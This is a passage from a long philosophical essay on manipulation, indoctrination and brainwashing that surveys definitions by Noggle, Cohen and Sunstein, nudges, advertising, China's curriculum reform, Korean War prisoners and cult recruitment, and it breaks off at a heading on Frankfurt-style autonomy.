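Other definitions concern how the influence affects the person's thinking, whether or not they notice it. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A canvasser who tells voters whatever works on their street, without caring whether it is a good reason to vote his way, fits this description even if some of what he says is true. For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. On his account, the manipulator needs the victim's reasoning to keep working because he uses it for his own ends.

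These definitions don't settle which kinds of reason count, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose Irving gets Tonya to give up smoking by telling her, truthfully, that it stains her teeth. He knows that she is vain and that cancer at 60 seems too remote to worry her. He has given her a good reason if the reasons that count are the ones she recognises. If they are the ones that matter most for her life, he has got her to do the right thing for a trivial reason. The problem is worse when the influence changes what someone cares about, because their old and new values give them different reasons.

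In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) lists ways a state of mind can go wrong, and so avoids a general theory of reasons. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. To manipulate someone is to try to move her beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals. In one example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is worried about layoffs at work. Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to argue. He gets her to attend to the wrong thing without telling her anything false or even new.

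One advantage of this account is that it doesn't treat any technique as manipulative in itself. Someone might describe starving children vividly to give the listener's sympathy its proper weight, which Noggle calls moral persuasion. If a psychologist uses conditioning to help a patient want what the patient already thinks is worth wanting, that is therapy.

Noggle measures these ideals by the influencer's own beliefs, for the same reason that a person who sincerely says the earth is flat isn't lying. So a racist who sincerely shares his fears with a neighbour doesn't manipulate him, though Noggle adds that his conduct may be worse than manipulation. This standard makes sense for deciding what to blame the racist for, but it is much less helpful for judging the neighbour's new hatred, which is just as unfounded whether or not the racist was sincere. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard,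 by which an influence is manipulative if it introduces something that really is faulty. Someone judging the change in a person will usually want Hanna's standard, and will need Noggle's only to judge the influencer. Noggle admits that his standard is also hard to apply to strangers, because to know whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be.

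Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty belief, desire or emotion must be of a kind that typically goes against the person's interests, or probably does so on this occasion. By her definition, a friend who inflates a nervous speaker's confidence just before a talk probably isn't manipulating the speaker.

These definitions all treat manipulation as a kind of trickery, but peer pressure need not involve any. If a girl's friends really will drop her unless she smokes, she is right to believe it and to be afraid. Some deception also isn't manipulation. Todd discusses Joel Rudinow's case of a man at a fork in the road who sends drivers looking for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he earns a dollar for each car. Rudinow thinks the man merely exploits a goal the drivers already have, whereas a manipulator would try to change it. Todd replies that if the man persuaded them to go to Minsk by inventing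 an accident on the Pinsk road, they would have a new goal but would still feel duped rather than manipulated. He suspects that manipulation requires some special knowledge of the target. In both versions, the lie is reason enough to object, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

### Pressure short of force

In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. This account fits nagging, sulking and peer pressure well, but it doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without needing to pressure him. Most of its supporters accept this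 and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

Some pressure doesn't seem manipulative either. A woman who tells her brother she won't lend him any more money while he gambles is pressuring him, but most people would think she was being frank. Rudinow handles such cases by counting pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness. His final definition covers both deception and playing on a weakness, so it handles more cases than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

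### Is there anything they share?

Noggle (2025) proposes in *Manipulation* that all manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery does this by introducing a false belief or a misplaced feeling, while pressure does it by getting the person to act against their own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia.

A father thinks that refusing ice cream before dinner is worth 6 to him and that ending his son's whining is worth 4. By his own reckoning he should refuse, but after ten minutes he gives in because the peace is immediate. That is a mistake, so Noggle's account counts the whining as manipulation. If the boy instead whines until peace really is worth 8 to his father, giving in is the better choice by the father's own standards. He then makes no mistake, even though his son has nagged him harder. Noggle would have to find some other mistake or deny that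 this is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim about akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) will convince people, and cites criticism by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen.

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, doesn't think manipulation can be sharply defined. He thinks a metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites the cases. The metaphor fits an influence better the more of certain features it has, such as exploiting a psychological vulnerability, concealing what the influencer is doing, bringing about something the person doesn't want, or departing from what people would expect in that situation. No feature is essential, and cases range gradually from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation. Todd had already suggested that resemblances of this sort might hold the concept together.

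Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. A host might, for example, steer the conversation towards a shy guest's favourite subject to put her at ease. Noggle would want to know what mistake the guest had made, and it is hard to find one. If the word covers this much ordinary tact, manipulation is often harmless, but calling something manipulation no longer gives any reason to object to it. Cohen and Noggle have been debating this in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. In their editorial, *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies scheduled the exchange for September 2026 and commentaries by four other philosophers for March 2027.

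Someone can judge a particular case without waiting for the outcome. Barnhill recommends identifying the feature that made people suspect manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a chapter from a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, likewise offers a working description instead of a single definition. It describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

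### The surgeon's choice of words

Suppose a surgeon can accurately tell her patient either that 90% of people who have a certain operation are alive a year later or that 10% have died. She chooses the first wording because she expects it to make him more likely to agree, and he agrees. He would have refused if she had used the second.

Whether the wording led him to the wrong choice depends on how many patients out of a hundred would survive without the operation, which neither sentence includes. Suppose seventy-five would, and he cares only about survival. Refusing would then have exposed him to a 25% risk of death to avoid a 10% risk, so the wording saved him from an error. If ninety-seven would survive without it, the wording led him to swap a 3% risk for a 10% one. Suppose that in this second case the surgeon knows this and wants the fee.

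| What manipulation is | Operation helps (75 survive without it) | Operation harms (97 survive without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reasoning altogether | No, he still thinks it over | No, for the same reason |
| Hidden influence | Yes, he doesn't notice the effect of the wording | Yes |
| Interfering with his response to reasons | Probably, since the wording decides him and not the odds | Yes |
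| Moving him from what the surgeon thinks ideal | No, if she thinks he would otherwise be too frightened | Yes |
| The same, but against his interests | Probably not | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No |
| Inducing a mistake | No, if he now gives the risk its proper weight | Yes |
| Operating him like a machine (a matter of degree) | Partly | More clearly |

On most of the accounts, the surgeon who wants the fee is manipulative. They differ on the well-meaning surgeon because on some the method itself is wrong, while on others the only problem is its effect on the patient's understanding of the risk. She could avoid both objections by telling him that with the operation 90 in 100 patients live and 10 die, and without it 75 live and 25 die. If he then chose the operation, we could defend his choice without a theory of manipulation.

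Her original wording is a nudge. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people make better choices, such as placing the healthier dishes in a cafeteria at eye level. Some nudges just present information more clearly, though even a nutrition label directs a shopper's attention to health and away from taste. Nudges that exploit biases cause more concern, and philosophers haven't agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

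Deliberate framing can be manipulative even when some framing is unavoidable. Defenders of nudges often argue that the surgeon has to mention one figure first and the cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it seems odd to complain that they chose deliberately. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He sees a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what Jones did.

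The reply shows that inevitability isn't a sufficient defence. It doesn't show that every deliberate frame is wrong, because part of what is wrong with Jones's bump is that it harms the rival. If Jones had used the crush to nudge a child away from the open door, nobody would mind. The surgeon still can't defend herself just by saying that she had to say something. She has to show that her wording helped the patient understand his situation, and explain why she didn't give him both figures.

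### Advertising

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man attacked by demons who give him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Critics have mainly objected to advertisements that convey no information. The Marlboro man, for example, associated cigarettes with vigour, although smoking causes lung cancer.

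Advertisements like these can work on beliefs or on tastes. A man who sees a commercial full of attractive young people might come to believe that the car in it will make him attractive. Or he might come to feel a glow when he sees the car, without believing anything about it. More facts might not remove the glow, so this change in taste could pass the information test. Asking about manipulation is more useful here, because we can object that the advertiser attached a feeling to the car that has nothing to do with it. By Noggle's 1996 standard, this would not be manipulation if the advertiser sincerely thought the feeling appropriate, though Noggle doubts that such advertisers exist.

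Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips gathered extensive evidence in 1997 that critics greatly overestimate its power over consumers. Todd adds that marketers typically know only general facts about human psychology, so they can't tailor their influence to one person as a manipulative friend can. This last argument becomes weaker as advertisers learn more about each customer.

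The case for manipulation has to rest on what the seller did. A foolish purchase is weak evidence, though it is easy to see manipulation when people buy things we wouldn't. In *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected, fairly or not, that they infer manipulation from choices they consider irrational, and that this shows contempt for people poorer than themselves.

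### Why people object to it, and when it may be justified

Manipulators often harm the people they influence, for example by emptying their savings or keeping them in a bad relationship. But people also object to manipulation that does them good, so harm can't be the whole objection. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and because it replaces their choices about their own lives with the manipulator's. The second reason matters because people usually know more about their own lives than the manipulator does.

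The most common explanation appeals to agency, or autonomy, but Sarah Buss doubts it. She points out that a manipulator typically relies on his victim to make a choice, so he hasn't taken the choice away. She also argues that a self-governing person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it and may even require it. One reply is that controlling one's life takes more than making one's own choices. The islander chose to move, but the agent had hidden what she needed to know to pursue what she wanted, which included living near a hospital.

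Sophie Gibert thinks it is a mistake to look for one special wrong in manipulation. In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, so we should ask which one. That question is useful, and in the agent's case one might point to a client's right to honest dealing. It is harder to name the right that a sulking friend infringes. If there isn't one, either the sulking isn't wrong or Gibert's theory is incomplete.

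Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is always wrong all things considered. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, her interrogator, must find it before it explodes. Most people would let him play on her emotions. Some philosophers think this manipulation is still a wrong, as manipulation always is, but that saving lives outweighs it. Others think the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply to her at all. If Irving could get the location just as quickly by honest means, he ought to use them on the first view, but he has no moral reason to prefer them on the second. Marcia Baron combines the two views. She thinks that tricking an opponent in a game isn't wrong at all, but that elsewhere manipulation is a wrong that a good enough purpose can outweigh.

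Cases are harder to judge when manipulation helps someone keep to her own decision. Suppose Tonya, after careful thought, has left an abusive partner, but is now tempted to go back. Irving gets her to stay away by making her feel guilty about how much her friends have done to help her leave. He has arguably supported her autonomy, although it would have been better to remind her honestly of why she left. One could say that he reduced her control for an evening and increased it over the following years. People who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later will not accept this defence.

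Much depends on whether Tonya still stands by her decision to leave. If she tells Irving that leaving was right but that she is lonely and may weaken, he is helping her do what she thinks best. If she has reconsidered and now believes that her partner has changed, Irving is setting her earlier judgment against her present one, and he can't justify that just by pointing out that the earlier one was hers. He may still be right about the danger, but then he is overruling her for her own good and should defend his actions on those terms. He would have an easier case if she had asked him beforehand to stop her from going back by any means.

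### Questions to ask of an influence

The more troubling the answers to these questions are, the stronger the case that the influence was manipulative and the resulting preference is suspect.

- Did the person know that someone was trying to influence them, and would it still have worked if the influencer had explained how?
- Did it leave them with a false belief, a feeling out of proportion to the facts, or their attention on something irrelevant?
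- Did the influencer make refusal costly, for instance by sulking or threatening to end a friendship?
- When they gave in, did they think they were doing the best thing?
- Did the influencer single out a weakness of this particular person, such as grief or a fear of losing their job?
- Had they agreed to influence of this kind, as people do when they go on a date or sit down to play poker?
- Could the influencer have got the same result honestly, and if so, why didn't they?

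## Separating teaching from indoctrination and brainwashing

Most of these questions assume an adult who could have noticed the influence and accepted or refused it, which a four-year-old can't do. Her parents choose her language, her bedtime stories and often her religion, and she can't meaningfully consent because she doesn't yet have standards for weighing reasons. Her parents can't wait until she has them, because she will only acquire them by being taught. Every upbringing therefore shapes what a person wants without their consent, yet most people object to very few upbringings.

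Philosophers of education call a version of this problem the paradox of indoctrination. Ranalli (2022) explains in *Indoctrination* that education aims to produce people who hold their beliefs rationally and with an open mind, but pupils must first accept some principles of reasoning that they can't yet assess. If a child asks why two contradictory statements can't both be true, any argument her teacher gives will rely on the rule she is asking about.

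Sonia Maria Pavel extends the problem to the whole classroom in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A teacher in Idaho received a reprimand for a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here" above drawings of hands of different skin colours. Bare walls also shape children's sensibilities, so taking everything down wouldn't have made the room neutral. Pavel concludes that any definition of indoctrination will also cover some unavoidable parts of growing up. But someone judging a particular upbringing still has to distinguish parents who read their daughter Bible stories from parents who lock her in her room when she doubts the stories.

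### Aim, method, content and result

The signs people usually point to when they suspect indoctrination all have counterexamples. These signs are the teacher's aim, the teaching method, the content of the lessons, and the pupil's closed mind afterwards.

A teacher might try to make pupils believe something regardless of the evidence and fail. Pupils may rebel against a teacher who pushes too hard, as Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena point out in work discussed in *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines* (Dahlbeck, 2021). *Another Look At Indoctrination* (Casement, 1983) argues that indoctrination doesn't require the intention to indoctrinate. A schoolmaster who grew up on an official creed may close his pupils' minds while sincerely believing that he is teaching them the truth. John White attributes the intention to the policymakers who set up a school system to prevent reflection, and regards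 such a schoolmaster as another of their victims. Rebecca Taylor thinks the schoolmaster shares responsibility with everyone else in authority over the pupils. This dispute matters much more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether the pupils' convictions are sound.

The method might be at fault if it gets pupils to believe things without enabling them to evaluate them rationally. However, Ranalli notes that indoctrinators often teach plenty of arguments. A pupil who has learned ten proofs of God's existence and a rebuttal to every common objection has reasoned a good deal, and we might still say she was indoctrinated. But nobody objects to having a child chant her times tables, which involves no reasoning at all.

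The content of what is taught is also an unreliable sign of indoctrination. If teaching an ideology were always indoctrination, teaching children that democracy is just would count, and so would most civic education. A definition limited to false or unjustified ideologies would be hard to apply, because reasonable people disagree about which those are. Teaching true and uncontroversial beliefs can also close minds, for example if a teacher trains pupils to regard any question about the shape of the earth as wicked.

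The remaining option is to identify indoctrination by its result, a closed-minded belief. Callan and Arena say that someone holds a belief closed-mindedly if an excessive emotional attachment to its truth makes them unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons against it. This criterion has the advantage of focusing on the pupil's convictions, which are what we want to judge. But some closed-mindedness seems harmless or even good. Few people would criticise a student for refusing to spend an afternoon on flat-earth videos. Ranalli accepts that on this view some indoctrination may be innocent. His own theory, in *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022), is that indoctrination works through content that teaches pupils both a doctrine and that it is wrong to consider the alternatives seriously. Someone could indoctrinate pupils with liberal democratic beliefs in this way as easily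 as with a religion.

A closed mind can be hard to recognise because indoctrinated people may know the opposing arguments well. In *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (2009), Siegel argues that the underlying fault is a "non-evidential" style of belief. A missionary may study the case against his faith closely to refute it, without ever letting it affect his confidence. Asking him what he knows about the objections would reveal nothing wrong, so it would be more useful to ask what would convince him that he was mistaken, and whether he has ever changed his mind about anything similar. Siegel also stresses that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can get over it, so a judge needn't declare someone's mind either open or closed for good.

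This literature is mostly about beliefs, but it also applies to preferences that depend on them. The diner who gave up her favourite dish after hearing of an outbreak would order it again once she learned it was safe. If someone had taught her that only a traitor would believe the dish was safe, her preference would still depend on a belief about the risk, but no news could correct that belief.

### Being able to change one's mind later

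The most promising way out of the paradox is to judge an upbringing by whether the child can later question what they were taught. William Hare, whose work Siegel discusses, describes an open-minded person as willing and able to revise their beliefs. Parents can tell a four-year-old that hitting is wrong without proving it, as long as at fourteen she can ask why, hear other answers and come to a different view. Siegel compares an indoctrinated person to someone in a "cognitive straightjacket" who is also too sedated to notice the restraint. By this standard, a child can have a thoroughly religious, socialist or patriotic upbringing without being indoctrinated.

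Open-mindedness is a modest standard because, as Siegel points out, someone can meet it and still reason badly. A person who commits a logical fallacy but withdraws the argument as soon as somebody points it out has not been indoctrinated and only needs better teaching.

Pavel objects that it would be absurd to demand a rational justification for everything a child absorbs. A philosophy teacher would have to justify teaching Aristotle, then teaching him in translation, and then using English at all. This is a good objection to requiring people to examine all their convictions, but Hare's standard requires only that they be able to revise a conviction when they have reason to. Pavel's other objection is harder to answer. She suspects that closed-mindedness about individual liberty worries us less than closed-mindedness about a religion, which would mean that our supposedly neutral test relies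 on our own values. We can check for this bias by swapping the doctrine. If a school punishes pupils for doubting equality, we can ask whether we would accept the same punishment for doubting the Trinity.

Dahlbeck doubts that anyone has the independence this standard seems to offer, because in any society other people's ideas both restrict and enable our own. Drawing on the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, he argues that reason alone is too weak to resist passions such as hatred, and that schools should protect social stability even if this takes some indoctrination. This might justify teaching small children to be kind before they can follow an argument for kindness. It is less clear why it would justify preventing older pupils from questioning what they learned.

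An adult's convictions aren't suspect just because she would hold different ones if she had grown up elsewhere. *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (DiPaolo and Simpson, 2016) uses the imagined example of Ernest, a minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women. His aunt tells him that he believes this only because of how he was raised. She could mean that his view is an accident of time and place, which is true of everyone's views, including hers. But Ernest had once been drawn to feminist ideas, until his seminary teachers chastised him for it. If his training was designed to make people believe things they would otherwise reject, he has a specific reason to be less confident in the beliefs it gave him. It therefore helps to ask what happened when a person first expressed doubts, as well as where they grew up.

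### When doubting feels like betrayal

In *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019), Mirja Pérez de Calleja argues that a subtly indoctrinated person can meet all the main conditions for autonomy, or governing one's own life. For example, a woman might grow up in a warm, close-knit religious community where nobody threatens her or forbids her a book. She reasons well, wants to have the values she has, and doesn't feel alienated from them when she considers how she got them (roughly John Christman's condition). But she has learned since childhood to feel ashamed whenever she imagines that the community's teaching might be false. She mistakes this shame for her conscience, so she always stops thinking about it at the same point.

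If we apply a theory based on whether she endorses her values, we will find nothing wrong, because the same shame affects her endorsement. Pérez de Calleja therefore adds a condition about emotions. Roughly, people reason and endorse their values autonomously only if the emotions they were trained to feel don't keep them from taking alternatives seriously.

The condition explains why a gentle upbringing can be as confining as a harsh one. It also risks covering too much, because most decent people are revolted when they try to imagine that slavery is acceptable, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their opposition to slavery less their own. A defender of the condition could reply that these people can still read a slaveholder's arguments, feel revolted and say what is wrong with them. The woman's shame stops her from getting that far. The two cases differ in degree, and a judge would have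 to see how she responds to an actual objection over months rather than in a single conversation.

### A new textbook in China

It is hard to measure how much teaching changes convictions, because governments tend to rewrite textbooks when much else is changing. China's reform of its senior high school curriculum was an unusually good opportunity to do so, because provinces introduced a new Politics course in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who started high school just before the change studied the old course for all three years, while those a year younger studied only the new one. The Ministry of Education had openly stated its purpose in 2001, writing that schooling should "form in students a correct worldview".

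The new textbooks contained more about the rule of law, state-owned companies and China's "socialist democracy". The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a 2013 survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. The respondents were 18.6% of those invited.

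The researchers couldn't just compare students of the two courses, who differed in age and home province. They compared changes between year groups instead. In an invented example, trust in officials averages 3.0 out of 5 among the last students in a province to take the old course and 3.3 among the first to take the new one. In another province, where the course stayed the same, it rises from 3.1 to 3.2 over the same two year groups. The new course then accounts for 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points. Cantoni and colleagues made this comparison for all the provinces at once by fitting an equation:

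answer = year-group effect + province effect + β × (1 if new course, 0 if old) + individual variation

Here β is the effect of the new course. The estimate would be misleading if something else had changed students' attitudes in the same provinces at exactly the same time, but the researchers found no sign of this when they allowed for school spending, changes of provincial leader and existing trends.

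Students who had taken the new course trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and unconstrained democracy. These shifts were about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' answers varied. The course didn't significantly change their sense of national identity, and their support for protecting the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to what the government wanted.

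The effect can also be expressed as a persuasion rate. Among people who would not otherwise have held a view, this is the share who hold it because of the influence. The median rate across the survey questions was 8%. At that rate, if 50 students in 100 would not otherwise have held a view, the course would have persuaded 4 of them. The rate was above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions.

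Students' answers covered the whole range from complete distrust to complete trust, which suggests they weren't just giving the answers they thought safe. The new course also had no effect on their trust in banks, foreign investors, charities or people in general, so it hadn't just made them more agreeable. Because so few had answered the online survey, the researchers persuaded 347 students who had ignored it to fill in a paper version. The effects went in the same direction as in the online survey on 8 of 12 measures. The results for trust in officials and scepticism of markets were similar, but those for the political judgment of ordinary people were quite different, so the finding about unconstrained democracy is less secure.

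Cantoni and colleagues conclude that an authoritarian state can effectively indoctrinate students. The reform clearly meets the aim and content criteria for indoctrination, because the government set out to shape beliefs and the new textbook taught that orderly political participation depends on the leadership of the Communist Party. It is less clear whether the reform meets the method criterion. Students memorised the textbook for the university entrance exam, which leaves little room for argument, but students on the old course had done the same, so the method can't explain the difference between the two groups.

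The study didn't measure whether the students' minds were closed, because none of the questions tested whether they would change their views in response to contrary evidence. An honest and persuasive book might produce shifts of the same size. Some of the change may also have been belief-driven, since students on the new course knew more about village elections, which could reasonably make China seem more democratic to them. To judge this fairly, they would have needed a textbook that also discussed the lack of competition between parties for national power. The study is still good evidence that a government can move opinion through one-sided teaching, even among able students who have internet access and know who wrote the book.

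### Prisoners of the Korean War

Brainwashing would have to change an adult in months as much as schooling changes a child over years. The journalist Edward Hunter brought the word into English in 1950, and Americans soon used it to explain why some prisoners of war in Korea were cooperating with their Chinese captors. One prisoner, Colonel Frank Schwable, a senior Marine airman, confessed to waging germ warfare, then retracted his confession after his release.

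If brainwashing means trying to replace someone's convictions through isolation, exhaustion, threats and group pressure, it certainly happened, but it is less clear that it worked. When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 4,400 American prisoners returned home and 21, less than half of one percent, refused to. Most of the 21 left China over the next dozen or so years.

Even those 21 weren't necessarily converts. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, denied having been brainwashed and said he had stayed to escape racism at home and get an education. More than 20,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners also refused to return to their own side. Few Americans called that brainwashing, although anti-communist prisoners in some camps had used violence to influence the choice.

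The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed returning American prisoners of war in 1953, and later 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through what the Chinese called thought reform. His 1961 book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* describes how interrogators kept prisoners awake and in chains while cellmates denounced them for hours, then treated them more kindly once they began to confess. The soldiers' thinking returned to normal soon after they got home. Very few of the Western civilians became lasting converts, though many came out confused and distressed.

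Edgar Schein, a psychologist who also interviewed returning soldiers, found that the captors were much better at getting prisoners to collaborate than at converting them. The captors separated officers from their men, withheld encouraging letters and rewarded informers, so that prisoners stopped trusting each other. Many prisoners signed petitions or made broadcasts without coming to believe in communism. Like the smoker who gives up only because of threats, they changed their behaviour but not their preferences.

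Schein described conversion as having three stages. The captors "unfreeze" a person's convictions by removing the relationships and routines that support them, then offer new convictions, and finally "refreeze" these by surrounding the person with people who share them. He thought the same process occurred in religious orders, military academies and other respectable institutions. His account also suggests that the soldiers' changes didn't last because the soldiers returned home to people who supported their old convictions.

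In 1956 the US Army called brainwashing a "popular misconception" and reported that government research had not found one conclusively documented case among American prisoners in Korea. The CIA nevertheless spent years looking for a reliable technique, using methods that included drugs and electric shocks. According to John Marks's 1979 history of the programme, its experiments always led to amnesia or catatonia at some stage. This is strong evidence that no method can implant chosen, lasting convictions in an unwilling person. Because the soldiers went home, it is weaker evidence about people who stay in the group that changed them.

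### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents and some psychologists thought that new religions were brainwashing young people. The Unification Church, whose members were known to outsiders as Moonies, was often accused of this. Critics said that recruits at its residential workshops got little sleep or privacy and heard long lectures, and that members showered them with affection.

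The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church for almost seven years and published the results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). About a thousand people attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 10% of them joined, and most of those left of their own accord within two years. If the workshops had overpowered people's wills, many more would have joined. James Richardson added that groups with such a technique should have grown quickly, but most new religions had trouble recruiting and keeping members.

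These figures are convincing evidence against an irresistible technique, but they don't show that the workshops had no improper influence on the ten who joined. An advertisement that persuades one viewer in ten may still have deceived that viewer. Barker's recruits could leave, and most eventually did, so her findings may not apply to groups that take members' passports or move them to a remote compound.

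### The dispute among psychologists and in the courts

In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked the psychologist Margaret Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect techniques of persuasion. Singer had studied prisoners of war who had returned from Korea, and thought cults used methods similar to those of the prisoners' captors. Her group reported that such techniques could compromise people's freedom and had seriously harmed thousands of individuals and families. In 1987 the association's reviewing board refused to endorse the report, saying it lacked scientific rigour. The board also said it didn't have enough information to take a position on the issue.

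Most sociologists of religion sided with Barker. They argued that the theory explained conversion no better than ordinary motives such as a search for meaning or friends, and that it gave families an excuse to have adult children seized and "deprogrammed". The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki disagreed. He thought too many former members described such experiences for the idea to be baseless, and accused his colleagues of blacklisting it. Sceptics replied that many of these people had learned to describe their past this way from the deprogrammers who got them out.

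Zablocki also argued that brainwashing explains why members find it hard to leave, more than why they join. A group can recruit openly and then make leaving unbearable by replacing a member's friends, income and sense of who they are. Barker's finding that most recruits left within two years counts against this explanation, at least for the church she studied, but not for groups that fewer people manage to leave. Her figures on workshop guests don't count against it, because they are about joining.

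American courts have mostly rejected claims of brainwashing. Patty Hearst, a newspaper heiress whom a militant group kidnapped in 1974, later joined her captors in a bank robbery. Her lawyer compared her treatment to that of the prisoners in Korea, but the jury convicted her. In 1990 a federal court refused to let Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe testify that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed Steven Fishman, who was accused of mail fraud. The court held that scientists did not generally accept their theories, and later courts have usually followed that ruling.

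These rulings concern what an expert may tell a jury, and they leave other legal claims open. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California allowed two former members to sue the Unification Church for fraud, because its recruiters had allegedly hidden which organisation they belonged to. Dick Anthony, a forensic psychologist and a prominent critic of the brainwashing theory, agreed that people can be influenced against their own interests. He thought courts should decide such cases on the facts, without what he called bogus expert testimony.

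### What is wrong with the methods

The prisoners in Korea were wronged whether or not they changed their minds, so the objection to their treatment can't depend on its success. A comparison with a woman on a strict religious retreat helps show what it does depend on. For ten days she sees no newspapers, sleeps five hours a night and hears the same doctrine every morning, surrounded by people who believe it. But unlike the prisoners, she knew the schedule beforehand and can leave whenever she wants.

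Isolation and exhaustion therefore aren't always wrong, but both are reasons to be cautious about the result. Isolation removes the people who might have raised objections, and exhaustion makes it harder to think of objections yourself. If the woman decides on the last night to give the order her savings, a decent abbot will tell her to go home, sleep and talk to her sister before she signs anything.

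Threats are objectionable even when the person is comfortable and can read outside news. A threat gives someone a reason to profess a belief whether or not it is true, and people who have to profess something every day may come to believe it to make life easier. Being unable to leave makes everything else worse, because the person can't escape the lectures, rest or find anyone who disagrees. If the retreat locked its gates on the third day, it would be imprisoning people even if the schedule stayed the same.

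Being physically able to leave a group isn't enough if a member would lose too much by going. Someone who would lose her home, her job and all contact with her children may be less free to leave than a prisoner with a month left to serve. The test is how much she would lose by leaving when she begins to have doubts, and whether the group created those losses. A church isn't responsible for a former member missing the singing, but it is responsible for ordering her parents not to speak to her.

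Children can't leave their families, so parents have to provide some of the protection that the freedom to leave would give. A child has some protection against a doctrine she never chose if she knows adults with different views, can read what she likes and keeps her parents' affection when she disagrees. A school that teaches the same doctrine but punishes doubt and cuts pupils off from outsiders comes much closer to the prison camp, even if its pupils live comfortably and most of them later lose their faith.

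When a conviction does outlast such treatment, one test is whether it persists once the person has slept, is safe, has met people who disagree and could leave without losing everything. If it fades, as it did for most of the soldiers, the captors' pressure had probably sustained it. If it lasts for years under those conditions, the change still came about illegitimately, but the person may by then have their own reasons for holding the conviction.

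## Checking how the preference was acquired

Someone indoctrinated in a camp or a cult may keep her conviction after she leaves, defend it sincerely and build a life around it. We could say that the conviction has become her own, or that it can't be because of how she got it. Many philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as living by motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Others treat it as a question about blame. The answers can differ, because someone may deserve blame for acting on a preference that nobody had any right to give her.

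### Endorsing a desire, whatever its source

Harry Frankfurt is the best-known defender of the view that it makes no difference how a person came to have a desire. He compares two drug addicts who cannot stop, one who detests the craving and one who is glad to have it. Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Frankfurt thinks the second addict has made the desire his own by endorsing it from a higher-order perspective, so he may be to blame for taking the drug. Frankfurt later added that the person must be wholehearted about the desire and that it must fit reasonably well with his other attitudes. If so, he wrote in 2002, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

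This view is attractive because hardly anyone would have preferences of their own if an unchosen origin disqualified a preference. Even John Christman, who thinks history matters, accepts in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that no person is self-made. Frankfurt's test is also easy to apply, since a judge only has to find out what someone wants and whether she is glad to want it.

However, if "endorsing" a desire means acknowledging that it is part of oneself, an addict could endorse a craving that somebody forced on him. If it means approving of the desire, people's faults wouldn't be their own, because most of us disapprove of our envy or bad temper.

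The view also has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. In 1975 Frankfurt imagined a devil or neurologist who controls someone's mind. If the controller keeps adjusting it, the person isn't free. But if he installs a stable character and then leaves it alone, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that the person may act freely.

### Ann and Beth

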